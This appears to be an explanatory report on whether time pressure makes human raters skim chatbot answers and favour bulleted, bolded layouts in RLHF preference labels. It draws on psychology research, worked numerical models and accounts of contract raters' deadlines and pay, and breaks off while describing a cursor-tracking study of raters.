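# Time Pressure, Skimming and the Preference for Formatted Answers in AI Training Labels

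## What a preference label is and how layout could enter it

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge found better. The judge is often a person, called a rater, who may be a crowdworker, contractor, expert or volunteer. Developers collect these labels in bulk and use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT.

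Chatbots often answer in lists, with headers and bold text. This may be partly because they are trained on labels from raters, who tend to choose answers formatted this way. One possible explanation for that preference is that raters who are short of time read only part of each answer and take visible structure as a sign of effort and completeness.

### From a choice to a score

The rater sees a prompt and two answers, usually from the model in training or a closely related one, and picks the better answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on how companies gather labels, describes early work at the AI company Anthropic that offered raters eight grades of preference, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, with no option for a tie. Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, does allow ties. Anthropic's training used only the direction of each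 choice, so a rater who found one answer far better produced the same training label as a rater who could barely tell them apart. The label records only which answer the rater preferred, and both may be wrong.

The label also leaves out the rater's reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call a label "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. They point out that the datasets available to outsiders record little of that situation. These datasets contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater identifier. They usually omit the rater's workload, breaks and time on task. People who study these datasets can't tell whether the rater read both answers to the end.

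Developers nonetheless treat the choice as evidence of what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this assumes the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many raters' responses recovers the true signal. They found cases where the first two assumptions look doubtful. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A rater scored another reply, which merely repeated the prompt, at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect the 47 came from careless reading.

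The next step turns labels into numbers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the book to which the chapter belongs, sets out the standard recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then usually take that same model, add a small layer that outputs a single number in place of text, and train it on the labels. The result is a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores connect to raters' choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

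P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from assuming that each answer has a positive strength, and that A wins with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of the answer's score gives the version above. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would not change the prediction. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time.

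Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions agree with the labels as closely as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a choice that the model gave a low probability leads to a larger adjustment. The program has no information about why raters chose as they did, so the model can reduce the loss by relying on any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answer, whether that is accuracy or bullet points.

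In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI-made labels behind the latest models is unknown.

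### One answer in two layouts

Suppose someone asks how to store fresh bread. One answer runs:

> Keep the loaf at room temperature in a paper bag or a bread box, and eat it within two or three days. Do not put it in the fridge, because the cold makes it go stale faster. To keep it longer, slice it, freeze it in a sealed bag, and toast the slices straight from the freezer.

Another gives the same advice in this form:

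> #### To eat within two or three days
>
> - **Keep the loaf at room temperature** in a paper bag or a bread box.
> - **Do not put it in the fridge**, because the cold makes it go stale faster.
>
> #### To keep it longer
>
> - **Slice it**, and freeze it in a sealed bag.
> - **Toast the slices** straight from the freezer.

The headers, bullets and bold phrases are format features, a term that also covers links and emojis. A program can count them without understanding the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text by counting the double asterisks that produce it, and paragraphing by counting line breaks. Length is separate from these features. The two bread answers have 57 and 56 words, so anyone who prefers the bulleted one is not simply rewarding more text.

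A format preference is a tendency to choose the answer with more format features when its content is no better. The cleanest test uses matched pairs, in which the two answers differ only in format, because a judge without this preference should pick each version about half the time. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, built 200 such pairs for each of several features by removing the feature from answers that had it. They measured how far various automated judges departed from 50%.

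Ordinary pairs are much harder to interpret because the answers can differ in content as well as layout. To show how style has changed, Lambert compares a one-sentence answer about sleeping better with a long one that has headings and lists, but the long one also recommends morning light and mentions seeing a clinician. A rater who picks it may just want the extra advice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set. When only one answer had list-style structure, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, but these pairs weren't matched for content either.

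### Three links from a deadline to a bulleted list

The explanation that starts from time pressure has three parts:

1. Time pressure, meaning a limit, target or pay rule that makes it costly for a rater to spend longer on a task, leads to skimming: the rater judges after reading only part of an answer.
2. Skimming makes layout count for more, because format features serve as a cue, an easily seen stand-in for quality that would take longer to check.
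3. The resulting labels teach models to format.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Raters might skim for reasons unrelated to deadlines, or skim and still choose the answers they would have chosen after a full reading.

To test whether time pressure causes skimming, researchers could randomly assign raters tight or generous time limits and record what they read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) shows that this recording is feasible, since it estimates how long a rater's gaze rests on each word. The link would be supported if raters with tight limits read a smaller share of the text, but not if both groups skipped the same amount. There is some reason to expect equal skipping, because Nielsen and Morkes found in *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective* that people on the web scan pages rather than really read them, and raters could easily bring that habit to work.

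Total time per task is a weaker measure. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that it rises with the length of the text, and a quick choice may result from skimming, fast reading or an easy comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues state that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but their experiments concern consistency and do not vary the time available.

Testing whether skimming gives layout more weight requires comparing raters who read in full with raters who skim the same matched pair. If full readers chose the bulleted bread answer 50% of the time and skimmers chose it 65% of the time, skimming would add 15 percentage points. If both groups chose it 65% of the time, raters would prefer the format, but skimming would explain none of that preference. The comparison needs an experiment that changes how much people read. Otherwise, a finding that skimmers favour lists could mean that the lists caused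 the skimming, because lists are easy to skim.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove a shift of that kind, because it always points the same way, while random errors cancel as labels accumulate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through the arithmetic for emotional strain from distressing material, and the same arithmetic applies to haste. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in the altered condition, and the condition shifts their choices by δ, the average shifts by f × δ. With one label in five affected and a shift of 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

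Shared conditions also make it harder to measure. Raters who work for one vendor under one quota resemble each other. In their example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a choice rate of only 53% gives the favoured answer a score advantage of about 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that a chatbot trained to the theoretical optimum would then multiply the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. These inputs were chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured f or δ for hurried raters in a real pipeline.

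There is firmer evidence that labels favouring formatting produce models that use more of it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data with every list removed, and it scored the listed version of a matched pair higher 51% of the time. The figure rose to 77.5% when they added pairs in which the listed answer always won, equal to 0.7% of the baseline data. Chatbots trained against reward models with such biases used more lists and bold text, especially when they kept generating new answers for scoring during training.

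In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) found a similar result by examining a language model's internal features. They trained a small add-on that adjusted interpretable features to fit the model to a set of preference labels, then switched off groups of those adjustments. In their smaller model, removing the style and formatting adjustments raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing those for concepts such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63.

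Both experiments used labels from AI systems, along with the artificial pairs that Zhang and colleagues added. They are evidence about what training does with a format preference once the labels contain one, and training would treat that preference the same way whether it came from haste or taste. Heavy formatting in models whose labels did not favour it would weaken the link between labels and formatting. Zhang and colleagues found some, so labels are evidently not the only source. Their reward model trained on data without any bold text still preferred bold in 57.5% of matched pairs, and a chatbot trained on the scores of a reward model filtered in this way used more formatting than before.

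### Rival explanations

Several other accounts predict the same labels without any hurry.

Formatting may help readers, in which case a rater who picks the bulleted answer has correctly noticed that it is easier to use.

Better models may format more, so raters who choose answers with lists may be choosing them for their sound content. Zhang and colleagues found heavy use of bold text and lists among the top models on a public leaderboard. Length raises the same problem. In a 2026 study of legal answers, *JudgmentBench*, about 66% of the advantage that better answers had over chance was associated with length. *JudgmentBench* does not call this bias, because a good legal answer may need the room to cover edge cases.

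Raters may prefer formatted answers because their instructions ask for formatting. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that every developer has to choose, among other things, the criteria and wording given to raters, and finds that technical reports often don't give reasons for such choices.

People may instead like formatted answers however much time they have to read. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in structure. Reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of cases, compared with more than half for vague or jargon-heavy answers.

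## Why a rater short of time would judge by layout

An explanation based on time pressure needs a reason for layout to count more when raters stop reading early, because a simple liking for formatted answers should be as strong after three minutes of reading as after twenty seconds. Psychology and economics offer most of the ideas needed, but researchers developed them by studying chess moves, house sales, survey questions, paintings and gambles, and hardly ever by studying how people compare two long answers side by side.

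### Stopping at good enough

Economists traditionally assumed that people assign a value to every possible outcome and pick the highest. Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed instead that they accept an option that meets a threshold. In one of his examples, a person selling a house considers any offer above $15,000 satisfactory. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first satisfactory one, even though a later buyer might have paid $25,000. Simon called the threshold an aspiration level, and suggested that it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. This behaviour soon became known as satisficing.

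The threshold saves a lot of work. In two chess positions Simon examined, the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Looking for a clearly good line of play instead of the best one cut the lines to examine to fewer than 100. His argument was theoretical, with illustrations, and he explicitly left open how often and when people actually choose this way.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys, which are closer to a rater's job. Answering a question well can take mental effort, and some respondents settle for a satisfactory answer. They may pick the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give much the same rating to quite different things. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, concluded that this habit can badly distort the correlations that researchers compute from survey data. Like raters,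 these respondents were working with text, though a survey question is much shorter than a chatbot's answer.

A rater who satisfices needn't favour lists. One who reads the left-hand answer, finds it acceptable and chooses it with barely a glance at the other will favour whichever answer comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues propose randomizing the order of presentation to detect satisficing, which should catch this rater. It would not catch one who looks at both answers and stops as soon as one seems likely to be better, because an answer keeps its bullets wherever it is placed. For layout to matter, the rater must have noticed it before stopping and must think it means something.

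Krosnick and Alwin base their theory of satisficing on respondents' ability, their motivation and the burden of the survey, so it doesn't require time pressure either. A bored rater with plenty of time could satisfice just as much as one with a quota, so evidence of satisficing is not by itself evidence of time pressure.

### Layout as a sign of effort

Satisficing explains why a rater stops early, but not why they would prefer the bulleted answer. One possible explanation is the effort heuristic, the rule of thumb that things that took more work are better. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004) tested this in three experiments, each of which varied how much effort participants believed an object had taken while keeping the object the same.

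In the first experiment, some participants were told that a poet had spent 4 hours on a poem, and others were told 18 hours. Those who heard the longer time rated the poem more favourably and thought a magazine should pay more for it. In the second experiment, participants compared two paintings and tended to prefer whichever one they believed had taken 26 hours instead of 4. Self-described art experts relied on effort about as much as novices did, so expert raters may have the same bias.

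The third experiment is the most relevant to skimming. Participants judged images of medieval arms and armour, and believed that a blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the final piece. Some saw a sharp image and others a blurry one. Effort influenced the ratings more when the image was blurry, which is consistent with people relying more on effort when they can't see the object well. Raters who skim an answer are in roughly the same position, because they haven't read enough to judge its quality well.

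The replications cast doubt on applying the idea to text. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first two experiments with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. It reproduced the result for paintings but not for poems, the only written work in the original experiments. A revised version of the poem experiment on another site, Prolific, gave mixed results. The replication did not include the experiment with blurry images.

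Another limitation is that Kruger and colleagues told people how long the work had taken, whereas a rater would have to infer effort from headers and bullets. In two online experiments with 462 adults, Székely and Michael (2023) tested whether people estimate someone else's mental effort from the length of a movement's path, its speed or the time it took. Only time had a consistent effect. A finished answer doesn't show how long anyone worked on it, so linking layout to effort relies on an analogy that these studies did not test.

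Even a rater who does see effort may not count it in the answer's favour. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of Great Art and Untalented Artists*, found that whether people infer quality from effort depends on whether they have in mind that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. By the same logic, a rater who believes that skilled writers get to the point could take four headers on a short answer as a sign of padding.

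Raters generally know that a machine wrote both answers in seconds, but they may still treat signs of effort as signs of quality. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on creative work, argues that AI has broken the link between effort and quality, since an image that once took 100 hours now takes ten seconds. However, *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 70 university students, found that signs of effort also improved opinions of AI-generated works. The sample is small, and the most influential signs were videos of the process and records of time spent, which raters don't see in a preference task.

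The wider explanation does not depend on the effort heuristic. A rater may have noticed, over hundreds of pairs, that the answer with headings usually covers more of the topic. That rater would tend to favour answers with headings without considering how much effort went into them.

### Choosing under a deadline

The best-known work on how deadlines change decisions comes from John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who published a set of simulations and experiments in 1988 and a book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, in 1993. Their benchmark was the weighted additive rule, in which a chooser scores every option on every attribute, multiplies each score by the attribute's importance, and adds up the results. In computer simulations with limited time, several simpler rules were more accurate than a weighted additive calculation cut off partway through. One was to compare the options on the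 most important attribute and ignore the rest.

The researchers then watched people choose between gambles. The screen hid each payoff and probability in a box that opened when the participant moved a mouse to it, so they could record what each person looked at and in what order. Under moderate time pressure, people mostly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. Under severe pressure, they also tended to switch to comparing the gambles one attribute at a time instead of evaluating each as a whole.

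The gambling experiments partly fit the idea that hurried raters judge by layout, since a rater can compare how organized two answers look in about a second but has to read both to compare their accuracy. The fit is poor in another respect, because every box on the gambling screen was equally easy to open, so people under time pressure could keep the attributes that mattered most and drop the others. In a chatbot answer, the quickest attribute to check probably isn't the most important one, and the experiments give little guidance about which of the two a hurried rater would keep.

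Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) argue that heuristics serve mainly to reduce the effort of a task. Judging an answer by its layout requires no reading and so saves a good deal of effort, which is a reason to expect raters short of time to do it. Psychologists also describe attribute substitution, in which a person facing a hard question answers an easier one without noticing the switch. A rater asked which answer is better might instead be deciding which one looks more thorough. If so, researchers would learn little by asking raters whether bullet points swayed them.

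Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to chatbot training. They write that preference labels can go wrong when raters under time pressure satisfice, settling for a judgment based on superficial features. Their data concern raters who contradict themselves, so this effect of time pressure is still a prediction from older research.

### A worked model

A small model with invented numbers shows how the parts could combine. It covers only how reading less could lead a rater to give more weight to layout, whatever the reason for reading less.

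Let d be the amount by which the formatted answer is better than the plain one, so that a negative d means the plain answer is better. From the layout alone, the rater expects d to be about 0.8, with a variance of 1. Reading for t seconds then gives the rater a second estimate of d, based on the content. That estimate is right on average, but has a random error with variance 60/t, so doubling the reading time halves the variance. The statistically best way to combine the two is a weighted average:

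judgment = (1 − w) × 0.8 + w × (estimate from content), where w = 1/(1 + 60/t)

The rater picks the formatted answer if the judgment is above zero. At 20 seconds, the error variance is 3 and the rater gives the content a weight of 0.25. At 180 seconds, the variance falls to one third and the weight rises to 0.75.

If the formatted answer in a pair is worse, with d = −0.5, the average judgment after 20 seconds is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = +0.475. After 180 seconds it is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.5) = −0.175. Individual judgments vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the rater picks the worse answer about 86% of the time after 20 seconds and 34% after 180. At 96 seconds, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer.

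This hurried rater favours the list more than the patient one does, but the two raters' judgments are equally scattered. The content estimate is three times as noisy after 20 seconds, but the rater also gives it a third of the weight, and for these two reading times the effects cancel exactly.

If the two answers are equally good, as in a matched pair, the rater picks the formatted one about 92% of the time after 20 seconds of reading and 68% after 180 seconds. More reading shrinks the preference for formatting but doesn't remove it, so finding the same preference among careful readers would not refute the model.

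An expectation of 0.8 is probably too strong. Over all pairs of this kind, the model predicts that raters choose the formatted answer 82% to 95% of the time. In the training set that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the answer with list-style structure won only 65.5% of such pairs.

Another assumption of the model is that both layouts are equally quick to read. If bullets help the rater find the content faster, 20 seconds of reading gives a better estimate, and the rater relies less on layout. The invented numbers also suit long essays better than the bread answers. At 240 words a minute, a rater reads 80 words in 20 seconds, which is most of the two bread answers combined but very little of two long essays.

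### Why a majority vote does not help

Developers sometimes collect several labels for a pair and take the majority so that individual errors cancel out. Suppose five raters judge the pair above with independent random errors. If each reads for 180 seconds, the majority picks the worse answer about 22% of the time, compared with 34% for a single rater. If each reads for 20 seconds, the majority picks the worse answer about 98% of the time, compared with 86% for a single rater. With 25 raters, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time after 180 seconds and over 99.9% of the time after 20 seconds.

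Voting amplifies the average rater's bias. The five raters don't confer and their errors are unrelated, but they all have the same expectation of a list, and counting more votes doesn't remove it.

Checking whether raters agree does not help either, because a manager who used agreement to measure care would keep the hurried raters. Two hurried raters give the same label on this pair of answers about 76% of the time, and two patient raters only about 55%.

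Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about rater state (a rater's attention, mood and similar conditions during the work). They say that averaging doesn't remove a persistent shift, even if every rater is independent. Reward models are usually tested by their agreement with labels held back from training, and they add that this test can't expose the shift if those labels come from the same raters.

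A real workforce would include both 20-second and 180-second raters. On the example pair, their pooled labels favour the worse answer once more than about 30% of them come from the 20-second raters. Below that point the labels still favour the better answer, but by less than they should, and a reward model learns a smaller gap between the two.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained psychological strain, rather than time pressure, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Their paper presents this hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no data from raters. Their evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where strain is better documented than in preference ranking. The planned pilot would measure the style of publicly available models, and they say it can't show whether raters' psychological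 state caused what it finds. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference grows with a rater's exposure to distressing material, requires records that only companies hold.

Some of the proposed checks would also work for haste. These checks involve using rater identifiers and timestamps, where these exist, to look for drift within a working session and for raters changing together when the rules of the job change. To test for haste, a researcher would look for a rising share of formatted choices late in a shift, or a jump in the week a vendor tightened its time limit. Finding no such drift, after allowing for topic, model version and instructions, would count against haste, as it would against the hypothesis the checks were proposed to test.

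### When the cue stops working

The example so far has used a pair in which the layout misleads, but if the rater's expectation is correct, the formatted answer is better in about 79% of pairs. A rater who always picked it without reading either answer would be right that often. Twenty seconds of reading raises the rater's accuracy to 80%, and three minutes raises it to 88%.

On those terms, skimming is arguably reasonable. A rater who spends 20 seconds on each pair can label 180 pairs an hour, compared with 20 at three minutes each, and the faster labels are only eight percentage points less accurate. A worker paid by the task has an obvious reason to hurry, and even a developer might prefer the larger set of labels.

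Judging by layout works only as long as layout goes with quality, and training can weaken that connection. Human authors tend to add headings when they have thought about how the parts of a subject fit together, but a chatbot can add them to anything. If the reward model gives points for headings, reinforcement learning makes them more common whether or not the content improves, because adding them is an easier way to raise the score than getting the facts right.

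Suppose this goes so far that formatted answers are on average no better than plain ones, while raters still expect an advantage of 0.8. The share of pairs that a rater judges correctly then changes as follows:

| Reading time per pair | Layout still predicts quality | Layout no longer predicts quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 50% |
| 20 seconds | 80% | 58% |
| 180 seconds | 88% | 82% |

The patient rater loses six points and the hurried one loses 22. Raters who noticed the change could lower their expectation and recover some of the loss, but a rater who hardly reads the answers has few chances to notice. The effect also has a limit, because if the chatbot comes to format every answer, the two answers in a pair look alike, and raters can't choose between them by layout until one has more formatting than the other.

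This has already happened to some extent with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference data, and that RLHF turns a slight skew into a much larger one. Chatbots trained with RLHF or DPO produce longer answers as a direct result. The same paper reports that two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length also made them worse at predicting raters' choices overall. On prompts where raters favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Length still carried some information about what raters wanted, and the corrections removed that information too.

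## How much time raters are given

Time pressure can explain part of the preference for formatting only if raters work under it. Leaked documents, interviews and a survey indicate that some do, and the best-documented cases involve contractors on Google's products. Other projects allow ten minutes, half an hour or several hours per task.

### Google's contract raters

The most specific limits date from 2023, when Google was hurrying to improve Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that raters at outsourcing firms such as Appen and Accenture had deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, according to documents that workers shared. Some raters earned as little as $14 an hour. The subjects ranged from medication doses to state laws. In one task, an Appen worker compared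 two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rated them for helpfulness and relevance.

Raters who spoke to the news site Insider described even tighter limits. According to Search Engine Land's summary of their accounts, *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, they had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better of two chatbot answers to a prompt. Some said they guessed because they had no time to research technical subjects. Such guesses would teach a model to format its answers only if raters based them on layout rather than choosing at random.

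Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who had warned Congress about the speed of the work, told Alba that an automated system flagged raters who took their time. Google rejected that description and said that Appen handled performance reviews and that suppliers decided hours and tasks. In the replies Alba quotes, no one disputes the three-minute deadline.

Google also said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other attributes instead. Raters judging presentation should notice bullet points whether or not they are hurried. The guidelines also allowed raters to check for misleading content using their existing knowledge or a "quick web search", and said that judging helpfulness did not require a rigorous fact check. Three minutes is less unreasonable for that task than for a rigorous one. Google added that ratings don't directly affect its models'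 output, but any label used to train a reward model also affects a chatbot only indirectly.

Workers continued to make similar complaints. A Google search rater wrote in Fortune (2024) that they worked against a timer and had a few minutes to judge each search result, less than the job needed. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a contractor on Google projects who checked facts all day with five minutes for each task. Another recalled a manager warning workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the vendor had not yet secured the project.

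Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that one vendor, GlobalLogic, has about 1,400 Google raters, with pay starting at $16 an hour. Google told Fraizer that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, was responsible for the raters' working conditions.

### What happens when a rater goes over

A rater who misses a time target may lose the task. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes reviewing AI output for an online employer whose software gave a task to someone else once the expected time ran out. The software also calculated performance from the time spent. A former worker for the gig platform Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that on some projects a task expired after an hour, and the worker wasn't paid for the work already done. Other Outlier projects had an expected time of five minutes per task but included essay-length texts to read, grade and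 comment on.

In other jobs the rater can finish the task but isn't paid for the extra minutes. A rater for the vendor Telus, who had five minutes to check videos that could last three hours, believed that pay stopped at the estimated time. If so, a rater on $14 an hour who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task would effectively earn $7 an hour.

Paying raters per task rewards speed even without a timer. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes an interview with Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India who labelled data for Invisible Technologies and earned more by completing more tasks. Vendors also track speed directly through average handling time, which FES, a German political foundation, describes as one of the most widely used measures in data work.

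AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. Of these, 69% had to meet estimated times. More than half of that group, or at least a third of the whole sample, said the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

The true share could be lower, because the organizers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. Respondents also held many jobs, including search rating and internet safety work, so the figures aren't specific to people who compare chatbot answers. A representative sample would be hard to draw, because public data don't show how many people do this work.

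More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time estimate was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Raters who skip a task don't rush it, but if careful raters skip long answers, more of the labels for those answers come from people willing to rush.

### Projects that allow more time

Raters worked more slowly on a 2025 dataset of 1,242 pairs of answers, which the data-labelling company Toloka supported. Butenko reports in *Modeling human preference* that a task took 10 to 15 minutes on average. Raters compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and usually wrote two or three sentences to justify each judgment. For truthfulness, they had to check claims and provide sources. Butenko's team told them to skip tasks that would take over 30 minutes or needed university-level knowledge.

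The team also limited each rater to 30 tasks a day, so that a few people doing much more than the rest wouldn't bias the results. At the average pace, 30 tasks would take 5 to 7.5 hours. Raters actually took 10 to 15 minutes per task, whereas Google's three minutes was a deadline, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The time allowed can vary even within one company. A passage from Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), quoted on the forum Hacker News, describes an Outlier worker who reviewed real chat histories mostly in 30-minute blocks, compared with the five-minute tasks described above.

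Professionals at Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, may spend hours on each task. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. Her first project involved writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. She had to install monitoring software, and the project stopped two days after she started. When Mercor offered her another project, evaluating chatbot conversations, she began on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. Insecure work gives people a reason to do as much as they can while it lasts, even when they are tired.

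Expert raters can earn far more than the contractors in the union survey, whose median wage was $15 an hour. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates of $24 to $300 an hour in law, medicine and finance, depending on the platform. One advert, AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, was for a job grading AI-written software changes for faults such as missed edge cases and weak tests.

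An expert's hourly rate doesn't show how long they may spend on each answer, and qualifications don't guarantee extra time. Fraizer reports that "super raters" at GlobalLogic, who usually had master's degrees or doctorates, earned $20 an hour or more for the same kind of work as generalists. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a company recruited biology experts, then gave them the same tasks as everyone else.

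### Reading time against the limits

A time limit is tighter when the rater has more to read. The table is based on an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, as in the earlier model. For fact-checking, it allows one minute per claim, with one claim checked for every 100 words of answer. The table leaves out the time needed to decide.

| Material | Total words | Reading only | Reading and checking |
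|---|---|---|---|
| The two bread answers and their question | 120 | 0.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| A 50-word prompt and two 300-word answers | 650 | 2.7 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| A 100-word prompt and two 800-word answers | 1,700 | 7.1 minutes | 23.1 minutes |

In 60 seconds, a rater could read the bread answers twice, but only a little over a third of the 650-word task. In three minutes, the rater could read that task once and have about 17 seconds left to decide. Five minutes would leave time to check two claims. A rater could finish the 1,700-word task in five minutes only by reading at 340 words a minute and checking nothing.

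The 10 to 15 minutes in Toloka's project would be enough to read any row in the table in full, but raters also had to write 10 to 15 sentences of justification. At 15 words a sentence and 40 words a minute, writing them takes about four to six minutes. Someone who spent 12.5 minutes on the 650-word task would have about five minutes left to check facts after reading and writing.

With a one-minute limit, raters can therefore read only short answers in full, while the effect of a three- or five-minute limit depends on the length of the material. A rater who can't finish reading may still choose correctly, for example by quickly noticing that one answer misunderstands the question. The raters' accounts don't include their choices, so they can't show whether the limits changed any label.

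### Raters who use chatbots

A rater who is short of time can also have a chatbot do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor reported seeing people use AI "all the time". More than ten thousand people worked across such projects, according to an internal document. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

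Time pressure may not be the main reason contractors use AI. The contractor who admitted using it said they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Reviewers on these projects also treat very fast work as a sign of AI use, along with repetitive words and AI-style punctuation, so contractors who finish too quickly risk being suspected of it.

Some of these signs appear only in written work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize the request, and rate and critique a set of answers. The style of a critique might reveal that a chatbot wrote it. If the chatbot only chose between answers, a reviewer would have little to notice apart from the speed.

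Evidence from paid online research suggests that such AI use could be rare overall. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Guntuku (2026) matched 712,930 study submissions with ChatGPT histories donated by the workers who made them, all weekly ChatGPT users. Only 1% of the submissions were AI-assisted, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. Half of the assisted submissions involved bounded responses, which the platform's detector for open-ended text did not cover.

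These workers took part in research studies and did not train chatbots, so the rate for raters could be quite different. Many AI trainers use chatbots for their tasks, against company rules, according to *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian summary of a New Scientist investigation.

A label from a chatbot reflects whatever format preference the chatbot has, so this shortcut could add to the bias towards lists. Careless labelling can also weaken that bias. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. If a tenth of all labels were random, a 65% preference for formatted answers would fall to 63.5%.

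## What raters read before they choose

A deadline limits how much a rater can read, but a rater may stop well before the deadline, or skim when there isn't one. Three research teams have recorded what people read while judging chatbot answers, one with a mouse, one with an eye tracker and one with both. People often paid less attention to the later part of an answer than to the beginning. The recordings provide much less evidence about why they did so, or whether layout then decided their choice.

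### Blurred text and a cursor

The closest record of raters at work comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a University of Minnesota study from November 2025. The team took 1,000 prompts, each with two answers, from the helpfulness section of a preference dataset Anthropic published in 2022. All the text on screen was blurred except the words under the participant's cursor, and software logged how long the cursor stayed on each character. Three people judged each pair, and the team named the dataset PreferRead.

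The items were fairly short, averaging 356 words, with an 84-word prompt and two answers of about 136 words each. The team also left out the longest tenth of the items, where skimming might be most common.

The 300 participants were native English speakers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and each received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. They were told to read both answers carefully, and the paper describes no time limit. The fixed fee still created mild time pressure, because someone who finished in 20 minutes would earn $9 an hour and someone who took 30 minutes would earn $6. Everyone received the same fee, so the study can't separate the fee's effect from ordinary reading habits.

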